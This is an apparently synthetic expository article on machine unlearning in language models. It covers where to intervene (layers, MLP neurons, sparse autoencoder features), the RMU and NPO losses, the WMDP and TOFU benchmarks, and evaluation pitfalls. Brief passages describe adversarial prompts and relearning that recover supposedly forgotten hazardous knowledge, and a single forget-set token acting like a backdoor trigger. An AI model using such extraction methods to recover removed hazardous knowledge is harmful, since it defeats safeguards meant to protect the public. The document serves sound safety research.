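# Choosing Layers, Neurons and Features for Knowledge Unlearning in Language Models

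## What unlearning changes in a language model and what must be chosen first

Machine unlearning makes a trained language model lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Much of the demand comes from law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to demand deletion of their personal data, and authors have sued over books in training sets. Another worry is that some of what a model learns from the web could help somebody build a weapon. Developers could meet any of these demands by retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted text, but that costs far too much to do on request. Researchers therefore look for cheaper methods, usually a short extra round of training and sometimes an intervention while the model runs.

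Removing knowledge of hazardous biology is a standard case of unlearning. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that could still explain how to culture yeast but could no longer help with synthesizing anthrax. They started from Zephyr-7B, an openly available chat model with 7 billion weights, and tested it on four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing earns 25%. Unlearning lowered the model's score on hazardous biology from 65.5% to 29.3% and barely changed its score on college biology (65.3% to 64.6%). Its virology score fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing, although the researchers had hoped to keep introductory virology. These figures come from the first version of the paper, which used a method called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning. The published version instead uses RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which pushes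 the model's activations on hazardous text toward a random vector.

Before that training started, Li and colleagues had to choose where in the model to act. They made three separate decisions: which layer's activations the training would disturb, which three layers' weights it could change, and which components within those three layers it could change. For the last, they chose only the components known as MLPs.

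### Layers, the running state and value vectors

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it carries a vector, a long list of numbers, which its layers revise one after another. Researchers call this vector the hidden state or the residual stream; we call it the running state here. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on each token's state separately. Both parts add their output to the running state rather than overwriting it, as *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) describes. In most work on unlearning, a layer's activations are the running state as it leaves that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the state into a probability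 for every possible next token.

The MLP has a convenient form. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write out its two weight matrices vector by vector and get

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,v_i,\qquad m_i=f(k_i\cdot x).$$

Here $x$ is the incoming running state, $n$ is the number of neurons, and $f$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Neuron $i$ has two learned vectors, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The product of $x$ with $k_i$ determines the neuron's activation $m_i$, and the neuron adds $v_i$, scaled by $m_i$, to the running state. The small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, so it has about 37,000 value vectors. Each layer adds all its scaled value vectors at every token, but only a few of them contribute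 much at any one token.

In Llama-type models, two matrices rather than one produce the activations $m_i$. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the two designs as equivalent for storing knowledge, because in both a final matrix turns the activations into a sum of value vectors.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) gave a reason to look for knowledge in feed-forward layers. It conjectured that keys detect patterns in the input and values supply the tokens that tend to follow. Geva and colleagues tested a similar idea by scoring every word in the vocabulary against a sample of value vectors and asking graduate students to look for a theme in the top 30 words for each vector. For one GPT-2 vector, the top words included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", as well as "burgers" and "sushi". The annotators tied 37% of the top words in GPT-2 to some concept,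 against 16% for random vectors. In a second model the figures were 55% and 23%. The difference is real, and the researchers think it is an underestimate because people find it hard to spot themes in words without context. But linking a vector to a broad theme like drinks is far from showing that it stores a specific fact, such as one about anthrax.

Unlearning research has largely adopted the memory picture anyway. Li and colleagues update only MLPs because they take MLPs to encode the model's knowledge. Fang and colleagues add the practical reason that attention handles context for every kind of text, so changing it risks broad damage. However, *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* points out that it is hard to trace a later behaviour back to single neurons, because each MLP's output is added to everything already in the running state.

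### What to lose, what to keep, and the ideal result

Every method starts from two collections of text. The forget set carries the knowledge to lose, and the retain set carries what must stay. In the definition that Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, use, the two together make up the whole training set, and the ideal result is a model trained on the retain set alone. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write the goal as

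$$p_u=\arg\min_{p}\,D(p,\,p^{*}),$$

where $p^{*}$ is the retrained model's distribution over outputs, $D$ is some measure of distance, and the minimum runs over whatever outputs the unlearning method can produce.

Four tests recur in this literature:

- *The WMDP Benchmark*, in its published version, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for hazardous knowledge, so a lower score counts as forgetting.
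- Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all, for a model to learn and then partly unlearn.
- Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, use real text, BBC news and the Harry Potter novels, and judge unlearned models on six criteria, among them verbatim recall, privacy leakage and tolerance of repeated requests.
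- MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, built from 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, serves as the usual check on what a model has kept.

TOFU uses fictitious authors so that nothing about them appears in a model's original training data. Anyone can then produce the ideal comparison by fine-tuning a fresh copy on the retain authors only. This isn't possible for hazardous biology, because nobody can list every passage in a web-sized corpus that bears on bioweapons. Li and colleagues instead used the PubMed papers behind their test questions as a stand-in forget set. With no retrained model for comparison, they aimed for the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. A model trained without those papers may well score higher, since it could presumably still work out some answers from ordinary biology.

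The retain set matters just as much, because it defines where forgetting should stop. For the Harry Potter task in MUSE, it consists of fan-wiki pages about the same books, which are closely related to the knowledge being removed. Li and colleagues collected general-biology papers to use as retain text but chose Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because their method worked better when the retain text was unlike the forget text. When the two were similar, the model relearned what it was supposed to forget. They concede that a method trained on Wikitext cannot identify exactly which biology to keep, and this is one plausible reason for the collapse in virology. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still pairs the WMDP corpora with Wikitext, checks retention on MMLU, and uses Zephyr-7B as one of its two models. Reusing the same data and models keeps results comparable over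 the years, but much of the evidence concerns models far weaker than current ones.

### Three losses that act on the answer

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model with an unusual loss, which is the quantity that training reduces. In the losses below, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with current weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability in the original model. $\mathbb{E}_f$ and $\mathbb{E}_r$ are averages over the forget set and the retain set.

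Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards, making the forget answers less likely at each step:

$$L_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_f\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, with $\lambda$ setting how much it counts:

$$L_{\text{GD}}=L_{\text{GA}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) treats the forget answers as dispreferred and lowers their probability relative to the original model:

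$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_f\!\left[\log\!\left(1+\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

NPO is more complicated than gradient ascent because gradient ascent's loss has no lower bound. The log-probability of an answer can fall forever, so training keeps lowering it at full strength even after the model has lost the answer. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent quickly reduced the model's general usefulness to zero and turned its output to gibberish. NPO's loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent times a weight, $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta=0.1$, the value that Lee and colleagues fixed in their MUSE tests, the weight is about 0.02 when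 $r$ reaches $10^{-20}$. For a 30-token answer, this happens when each token has become, on average, only about five times less likely.

All three formulas use the model's final output and don't specify a layer. Training may then change any weight that affects that output. But a method like RMU computes its loss from activations partway through the model, so someone has to choose the layer.

### Sparse autoencoder features

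Neurons are awkward units to select, because many respond in contexts that have nothing to do with one another. One hypothesis, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) sets out, is that models pack more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, so the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separately trained network that tries to pull them apart. It takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

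$$c=\mathrm{ReLU}(Mx+b),\qquad \hat{x}=Dc.$$

The encoder, with weights $M$ and $b$, computes a list $c$ of feature activations, using ReLU to replace negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation $x$ as $\hat{x}$, a sum of feature directions (the columns of $D$), each multiplied by its feature's activation. Some versions add a constant to this sum. Training reduces the difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ and penalizes active features, so that only a few out of thousands are active at a time.

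A toy case shows the steps. Let the activation have two numbers, $x=(3,2)$, and let the SAE have three features, which we might label "virus", "laboratory" and "cookery". The encoder's rows are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and each has a bias of $-0.1$. Multiplying out gives 2.9, 1.9 and $-5.1$, and ReLU turns the last into 0, so $c=(2.9,\,1.9,\,0)$. Let the decoder directions be $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-0.5,-0.5)$. Then

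$$\hat{x}=2.9\,(1,0)+1.9\,(0,1)+0\,(-0.5,-0.5)=(2.9,\,1.9),$$

which is close to the original but a little off.

Suppressing "virus" by setting its activation to zero before decoding gives $(0,\,1.9)$. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested two small Gemma models on hazardous biology and found that zeroing did not work and that they had to set features to negative values. If "virus" is set to $-5$, the decoder returns $(-5,\,1.9)$. When that vector is put through the encoder again, "cookery" has an activation of 3.0, although nothing in the text concerned cooking. Three directions do not fit into two dimensions without overlapping, so a large change along one can activate another. A real SAE has the same problem with thousands of directions.

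Researchers rarely need to train an SAE from scratch. Lieberum, Varma and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, an open set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Google has since published a second set for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion weights.

### Five choices that often go by one name

When a paper reports "unlearning at layer 10", the phrase can refer to several different decisions.

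- The target layer is the layer whose activations the loss tries to change. Methods that work on the output, such as NPO, do not have one.
- The updated layers are those whose weights training may alter. With a loss on activations they must lie at or before the target layer, since later weights have no effect on it.
- The editable region is the set of neurons or weights, inside the updated layers, that training may change while everything else stays fixed. It can be all the MLPs, one matrix in each, or a scattering of value vectors.
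- The SAE layer is where a sparse autoencoder reads the running state.
- The selected features are the SAE features to suppress, and picking them is a separate problem from picking the layer.

Four works that have little in common on these points:

| Work | Where the method reads the model | Which layers it changes | What it changes inside them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Activations at layer ℓ | ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ | MLP weights |
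| Fang and colleagues | Activations at the last of several selected layers | All the selected layers | The last MLP matrix |
| Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* | Final output | Any layer | 10% of the value vectors |
| Farrell and colleagues | Activations at the SAE's layer | No weights at all | Activations of selected features |

These distinctions affect what a result can prove. Li and colleagues tried target layers from the third to the last and kept what worked. They updated three layers because that was enough and saved memory. A search like this can find the best target layer without showing that the hazardous knowledge sits there, because the changed weights are spread over three layers and the disturbed activations affect every later layer. Finding the parts of a model responsible for particular knowledge is called localization. Many methods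 rely on the assumption that localization shows where to intervene, which the 2025 study in the table disputes.

### Changing weights and changing activations

Fine-tuning produces new weights, so anyone who runs the model with them runs the unlearned version without extra software. An SAE edit leaves the weights unchanged and acts at run time. Software reads the running state at one layer, encodes it, alters the selected features, decodes the result, and puts it back before the next layer continues. This takes some extra computation each time. It can also reduce accuracy on harmless text, because the decoded state differs slightly from the original even when no feature has been altered, as $(2.9,\,1.9)$ differed from $(3,\,2)$.

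A run-time edit is easy to switch off, which suits a company that offers its model only through an interface. Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the full one to vetted virologists and security researchers. With a run-time edit, the same weights could serve both groups. But a run-time edit can't protect openly released weights, because anyone can download the model and run it without the edit.

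An unlearning method can change a model's weights and still only suppress knowledge, according to Ren and colleagues. They class RMU as such a method, and they doubt that gradient ascent, which aims to remove knowledge, does so. Adversarial prompts can still draw out supposedly forgotten answers, and relearning can restore them. When Li and colleagues gave an unlearned model further training on cybersecurity text, its score on the hazardous questions recovered.

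## Comparing forgetting and retention across choices of layer or feature

A single unlearning run at each of two layers rarely shows which layer is the better target, even if the researcher reports both how much the model forgot and how much it kept. Unlearning is gradual, and stronger training makes the model lose more of the forget set and, usually, more of everything else. Each run gives only one point on this trade-off, and the same number of training steps can move the model much further along it at one layer than at another.

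Here is an example with invented numbers. Forgetting ranges from 0 (nothing lost) to 1, and retention is a fraction of the original model's score.

| Forgetting reached | Retention, layer 6 | Retention, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Layer 6 is the better choice at a forgetting score of 0.6, but layer 18 is better at 0.9. Suppose that 100 training steps bring forgetting to only 0.3 at layer 6 but to 0.6 at layer 18. A paper comparing the layers after 100 steps would then report forgetting of 0.3 and retention of 0.98 for layer 6, and 0.6 and 0.80 for layer 18, which doesn't show which layer is better. Comparisons of SAE features have the same problem because the result depends on how many features the researcher suppresses and how far below zero the researcher sets their activations.

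*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) compares its own method, GraphSU, with another method, GRU, on GPT-2 Medium. GRU leaked less of the forget set (38% against 47%), but its perplexity on retain text was 79, against 3.3 for GraphSU. Perplexity measures prediction error, and its best value is 1. GRU is better if damage is not limited, but any perplexity limit from 5 to 50 would rule it out in favor of GraphSU.

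### Extraction strength

Drawing such a curve requires a score for how much of an answer the model still holds. In their 2025 test of localization, Lee and colleagues used extraction strength (ES). Take a question whose answer has $T$ tokens. Give the model the question and the first $k$ tokens of the answer, and let it continue with its most likely next token each time. If $k^*$ is the smallest $k$ from which the model completes the answer exactly, then

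$$\mathrm{ES}=1-\frac{k^*}{T}.$$

A model that recites a ten-token answer from the question alone has an ES of 1, and a model that needs the first four tokens has 0.6. Forget strength (FS) and retain strength (RS) are averages over the two sets, arranged so that higher is better for both:

$$\mathrm{FS}=1-\mathbb{E}_f[\mathrm{ES}],\qquad \mathrm{RS}=\mathbb{E}_r[\mathrm{ES}].$$

ES requires exact wording, so one changed token near the end can make a nearly verbatim answer look forgotten (*Learning What to Forget*, 2026). If only the last token is wrong, ES is 0, the same as if every token were wrong. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) also scored paraphrased TOFU answers, and methods can rank differently on the original and paraphrased wording. In a test of unlearning 10% of the authors from the small model Phi-1.5,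 gradient ascent cut ES on the original wording from 0.53 to 0.25, the lowest of six methods. On the paraphrases, it cut ES only from 0.18 to 0.16, while gradient difference reached 0.03.

### Which measures hold up

Despite this weakness, ES has done well whenever researchers have tested the metrics. Wang and colleagues compared five metrics by checking whether each metric's score before an attack on the model predicted its score afterward, and found that ES was the most reliable.

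Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) ran a larger audit of 12 metrics in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared code base for unlearning research. To test faithfulness, they trained 30 models with the forget knowledge and 30 without it, then measured how well each metric separated the two groups (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). To test robustness, they started with about 400 unlearned models and, for each metric, kept those that retained at least 80% of their usefulness and counted as unlearned on that metric. They then either rounded the weights to 4-bit precision or trained for one more pass on the forget set. A robust metric should not show the knowledge returning after rounding, and after retraining it should not rise faster than it does for a model that never saw the data.

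That rule penalizes only rises in a metric's score, so a metric could pass because rounding had garbled the model's output and lowered the score. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) repeated the audit with 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models, and penalized movement in either direction. The overall scores below combine faithfulness and robustness.

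| Metric | What it measures | Faithfulness, Dorna and colleagues | Overall, Dorna and colleagues | Overall, Lee, Kim and Jo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | How much of the answer the model needs before it can finish it | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Truth Ratio | How probable wrong answers are next to the right one | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| ROUGE | Word overlap with the right answer | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
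| Min-K membership inference | Whether the text looks like training data | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Lee, Kim and Jo's own measure scored highest, at 0.95, and ES was again the best of the metrics that use only the model's output. Their measure inserts the unlearned model's running state, one layer at a time, into the original model and checks whether the original can still produce the answer. When they added this measure to the score for choosing settings, NPO's best learning rate rose from 0.00002 to 0.00005, so the choice of metric can change which setting scores best. However, both audits used TOFU and the same 1-billion-weight Llama model, and it isn't clear whether the ranking holds for hazardous knowledge in larger models.

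### Two controlled comparisons

Lee and colleagues get a whole curve out of one unlearning run. They train until forget strength is close to 1 and then mix the new weights $\theta$ with the original weights $\theta_o$:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_o+\alpha\,\theta.$$

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 produces 21 models, from untouched to fully unlearned, and each gives one point on the curve. Wang and colleagues introduced this technique and found that ES changed smoothly with $\alpha$ but was very sensitive to training settings.

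MU95 measures forgetting at a fixed level of retention. It is TOFU's forget quality score when TOFU's model utility score has fallen to 95% of its original value. Model utility combines results on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. Forget quality is based on a statistical test of whether the unlearned model's Truth Ratios could have come from a model trained only on the retain set. Lee and colleagues report it on a logarithmic scale, where 0 is the best possible value, and their Llama model starts at about −20.

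AUES (area under the extraction strength curve) covers the whole trade-off:

$$\mathrm{AUES}=\int \mathrm{RS}\;d(\mathrm{FS}).$$

The invented table shows how the two kinds of comparison can differ. If we draw straight lines between the points, layer 6 reaches 0.41 forgetting when retention falls to 0.95, while layer 18 reaches only 0.15. The areas up to 0.9 forgetting are nearly equal, at 0.774 and 0.765. A developer who can accept only a 5% loss should clearly choose layer 6, but the areas don't show this. Areas are more useful for testing whether a method of choosing layers helps across the whole range.

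Areas also need a common starting point and scale to be comparable. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) divides scores by their starting values, because its curves begin from differently trained models. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) counts only MMLU accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. By that measure, a model that falls from 60% to 42.5% has lost half of its usefulness, compared with 29% if raw accuracy is used.

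AUES also has the problem of rewarding forgetting all the way up to 1, although even a retain-only model can complete the ends of some answers. MU95 avoids this problem because it uses forget quality, which makes the comparison with a retain-only model. Including that comparison can greatly change how methods rank. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods by forgetting, usefulness and privacy, where the privacy score measured resemblance to the retain-only model, and gradient difference came last. When they dropped privacy from the score but kept the same models and measurements, gradient difference came first, and SimNPO, a variant of NPO, fell from first to sixth.

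Even a well-controlled result may hold only for one forget set. Wang and colleagues compared methods for making Llama-2-7B forget 5% of the TOFU authors, mixing weights until retention was roughly equal across methods. NPO lowered ES on the forget set from 0.77 to 0.11, while gradient ascent lowered it only to 0.70. With 1% of the authors, gradient ascent did better, reaching 0.13 against NPO's 0.25.

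### Reading a score near 25%

Curves built on ES need a reference answer for the model to complete. WMDP questions are multiple-choice, so they need a different kind of score. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024), for example, takes the letter from A to D that the model scores highest as its answer, and counts accuracy close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, as success.

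But 25% is only an average. For a model that guesses on $n$ questions, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times0.75}{n}}.$$

For a model guessing on 2,000 four-choice questions, about the size of WMDP's cybersecurity part, the standard error of accuracy is 0.97 percentage points. About 95% of such models would score between 23.1% and 26.9%. On the 1,273 biology questions, the range is 22.6% to 27.4%. When models unlearned at two different layers are tested on the same questions, the error in the difference between their scores depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If that happens on 400 of 2,000 questions, the standard error is about $\sqrt{400}/2000$, or one point, so a gap under two points is weak evidence that the choice of layer matters.

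To score far below the 25% chance level, say 10%, a model would have to recognize many right answers in order to avoid them, so it must still have some of the knowledge. A score slightly below 25% may be due to chance, or the model may be choosing the same letter almost every time, and that letter is correct less often than the others. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) follows the usual convention that lower scores are better, but scores below 25% are not evidence of further forgetting.

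A model that knows nothing about the subject may also score above 25%. Farrell and colleagues found that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biology questions, so a model that is good at guessing from the options could do well without knowing the biology. They also found 172 questions that a small Gemma model answered correctly in every ordering of the options, including 39 that it still answered correctly in every ordering when they left out the question. Pushing such a model down to 25% means damaging its ability to guess as well as its knowledge. *SHRED* (2026) adds that many WMDP questions depend on knowledge from outside the benchmark's forget texts. In cybersecurity, only 46% of the correct answers shared even one long word with those texts, and many of the matches were coincidental.

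Two models near 25% can also behave very differently. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the biology questions. The original model chose it 12% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a model unlearned with RMU and 94% for one unlearned with NPO. Measured accuracy also depends on how the answer is read. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, put an optimized string of tokens in front of the biology questions to draw out supposedly forgotten answers. Accuracy was 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the four letters, but 26.3% when they checked what the model wrote.

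### Retention close to the target

Most MMLU subjects have nothing to do with hazardous biology, so a model's average MMLU score can stay high while it loses knowledge of ordinary virology, as happened in Li and colleagues' experiments.

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured the damage from unlearning at many distances from the target. They reduced WMDP's biology questions to 584 topics, retrieved up to 1,000 of the nearest Wikipedia articles for each, and had a Claude model write five questions per article. They used the resulting questions, about 353,000 in total, to test eight unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B. All eight lost the most accuracy close to the hazardous topics, although earlier tests of the same methods on MMLU had found minimal loss. Most recovered with distance, but gradient difference was among those that stayed well below the original model at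 every distance. Models unlearned at two different layers could therefore have equal MMLU scores but differ a good deal on vaccines or basic immunology.

In the same experiment, accuracy fell much further on the WMDP questions than on new questions about the same topics. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular phrasings more than the underlying concepts. Part of the gap might come from the two sets having different writers and source material, but a low WMDP score is still weak evidence that a model has forgotten a topic.

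### Choosing a layer on the test questions

Picking a layer usually involves a search. Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 trials, which for RMU covered every combination of three learning rates, three strengths of the push and three target layers (6, 11 and 16 in a 16-layer model). If researchers use the same questions to pick the best combination and to report its score, that combination will look better than it is.

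Suppose a model has 32 layers and unlearning at any of them would leave a true accuracy of 27%. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is about one point, and the lowest of 32 independent scores falls about two standard errors below the average. The researcher would report a best layer at 25% even though every layer was equally good. In practice the bias is smaller, because all the layers are tested on the same questions and share some of the error. The bias grows as the search adds more layers, learning rates or features.

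Dorna and colleagues defend tuning on the forget set for TOFU and MUSE, where the task is to erase exactly those texts. Their argument is reasonable for a developer with a fixed list of texts to delete. It doesn't apply to WMDP, whose questions represent a much larger body of knowledge, or to claims that a particular layer is generally the right one for a kind of fact.

The remedy is to choose settings on data separate from the final evaluation. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tuned their methods on invented people who do not appear in the final evaluation of *LACUNA*, a test with personal data planted in known weights. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) selected settings by the retain score minus the forget score, using only training results to keep the test questions out of the choice. Subtracting the scores, however, gives one point of forgetting the same weight as one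 point of retention.

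## Layer choice when activations are pushed toward a random vector

Li and colleagues searched for the best layer to target with RMU. The layer they found may have worked best because the hazardous knowledge is located there, or for a more ordinary reason, such as the size of the activations at that depth.

### The RMU loss

RMU trains one copy of the model and keeps a second, frozen copy for reference. Let $h_\ell(t)$ be the running state of the copy in training as it leaves the target layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and let $h^0_\ell(t)$ be the same state in the frozen copy. For texts of $T$ tokens, Li and colleagues define

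$$L_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_f\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t}\lVert h_\ell(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\Big],\qquad
L_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t}\lVert h_\ell(t)-h^0_\ell(t)\rVert^2\Big],$$

and train on $L_{\text{forget}}+\alpha L_{\text{retain}}$. The double bars stand for the length of a vector, also called its norm.

The vector $u$ sets the direction of the push. Li and colleagues draw each of its entries at random between 0 and 1, rescale the vector to length 1, and keep it fixed throughout training. Since no entry is negative, two vectors drawn this way tend to point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The direction does not have to be random. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced $u$ with a direction associated with truthfulness in Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B. RMU still removed hazardous knowledge, and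 the models also did better on a test of truthful answers.

The coefficient $c$ sets the length of the target vector, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the retain loss penalizes changes on harmless text. The retain loss starts at zero because the two copies of the model start out identical. With $\alpha=1200$, the value used for Zephyr-7B, moving the hidden state by a distance of 0.1 at every retain token adds 12 to the total loss.

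Only the MLPs in layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$ change. With layer 7 as the target, these are layers 5 to 7, and roughly two dozen later layers keep their original weights and any facts stored in them. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that later layers have difficulty processing a state that was lengthened early in the model. A likely reason is that each layer rescales the state to a standard length before using it, which shrinks the rest of the state after a large push along $u$.

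The forget loss applies equally to every token in the hazardous papers, including ordinary words. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes pushes of this kind for ignoring which features a text activates. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), Dang, Hoang and colleagues found that a single token from the forget set can disrupt an unlearned model's answer to a harmless question. They compare the effect to a backdoor, in which a trigger word sets off planted behavior, and argue that unlearning hides knowledge rather than erasing it.

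### How layer 7 was chosen

Li and colleagues used the search to choose layer 7 and $c=6.5$ for Zephyr-7B, without first measuring where the model stores biology or cybersecurity knowledge. With these settings, RMU cut accuracy on hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2% and on cybersecurity from 44.0% to 28.2%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 57.1%.

For the larger Yi-34B, they chose layer 15 and $c=300$, 46 times the earlier value. RMU worked about as well, lowering biology from 75.3% to 30.7% and MMLU from 72.6% to 70.6%. If such different values of $c$ suit different models and depths, a search over layers that holds $c$ fixed could favor the layers that happen to suit that value.

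### The sweep with a fixed coefficient

In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) varied RMU's target layer from 3 to 31 on Zephyr-7B. They kept everything else the same, with $c=6.5$, $\alpha=1200$, Wikitext as the retain set, and 500 training steps. RMU lowered WMDP accuracy when the target was one of layers 3 to 10, but mostly failed from layer 11 onward.

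They also tracked the norm of the running state on forget text during training. In the early layers, the norm began below 6.5 and climbed quickly toward it, and the forget loss converged to a low value. In the middle and late layers, the norm began above 6.5 and hardly moved, and the loss did not converge. The state grows as it passes through the model because each layer adds to it. On this account, RMU stops working at the depth where the state becomes longer than the target.

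The squared distance itself does not forbid a long state from shrinking to a shorter target. An example with invented norms shows why shrinking may be hard in practice. Suppose the state on a hazardous token has norm 2 at an early layer and 30 at a late one, and is perpendicular to $u$ in both cases. The starting losses are

$$2^2+6.5^2=46.25\qquad\text{and}\qquad 30^2+6.5^2=942.25.$$

The easiest change for the MLPs to learn is adding the same vector, $6.5u$, to every hazardous token. At the early layer, this cuts the loss by 91%, to 4. The new state has norm 6.8 and a cosine similarity of 0.96 with $u$, so little of the original content is left once the next layer rescales it. At the late layer, the same addition cuts the loss by only 4%, to 900. The norm rises from 30 to 30.7, the cosine similarity with $u$ is 0.21, and later layers receive nearly the same state as they would without the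 addition.

To do better at the late layer, the three MLPs would have to cancel a long vector that differs from token to token and leave retain text undisturbed. This is much harder than adding a constant. The difficulty fits the norms that Dang and colleagues observed, which rose at early layers and stayed the same at late ones.

### What the theory covers

The claim about norms is an observation. Dang and colleagues also derive two results, but neither implies that a state with norm greater than $c$ must stay unchanged.

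The first starts from the assumption that unlearning has succeeded, so that the state on every hazardous token equals $cu$ plus a small random error with variance $\eta$. Let $g$ be the computation in the layers after the target, $J$ its derivative at $cu$, and $W$ the matrix that turns the final state into a score for each possible next token. To a first approximation, the scores then follow a normal distribution,

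$$\mathcal{N}\big(W g(cu),\ \eta\,WJJ^{\top}W^{\top}\big).$$

The center of this distribution is the same for every hazardous prompt, so the prompt no longer determines the answer. The researchers interpret the randomness around that center as a sign of low confidence. To check this, they had the original and unlearned models write 30 tokens for each of 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the highest score at each token. The unlearned model's highest scores were lower and less spread out than the original's.

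Their second result links $c$ to direction. If $\hat h$ is the average state on forget text and $\epsilon$ is the error, they obtain

$$c=\frac{\lVert J(\hat h-\epsilon)\rVert}{\lVert Ju\rVert}\,\cos\!\big(Ju,\;J(\hat h-\epsilon)\big),$$

and conclude that a larger $c$ goes with a state more closely aligned with $u$. The derivation is odd, because it selects the $c$ that changes the later layers' output least, whereas the point of RMU is to disrupt that output. The prediction does hold at layer 7, where raising $c$ moved the cosine similarity toward 1. It also lowered WMDP accuracy further, at the price of a clear drop on MMLU. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula does not directly settle which $c$ suits which layer.

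For that question they turned to a measurement they call noise sensitivity. They took the average state on forget text, added a fixed noise vector $\xi$, and recorded how much the output of later layers changed relative to its original size:

$$\Phi=\frac{\lVert g(\hat h+\xi)-g(\hat h)\rVert^2}{\lVert g(\hat h)\rVert^2}.$$

Here $g$ covers the model only up to the layer under study. In the original Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, sensitivity fell in deeper layers. The researchers infer that later layers need a larger disturbance to produce the same amount of randomness.

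This is weaker support than it looks, because $\Phi$ would fall with depth even if the layers had no special robustness. Suppose noise of length 1 passes through unchanged. As the norm of the state grows from 2 to 30, $\Phi$ falls from $(1/2)^2=0.25$ to about 0.001. Noise sensitivity may therefore be a second measure of the state's growth.

### Adaptive RMU

If the trouble is a target of the wrong length, the obvious repair is to let the length follow the layer. Adaptive RMU, which Dang and colleagues propose, replaces $c$ with a multiple of the original state's norm:

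$$L_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_f\Big[\big\lVert h_\ell-\beta\,\lVert h^0_\ell\rVert\,u\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

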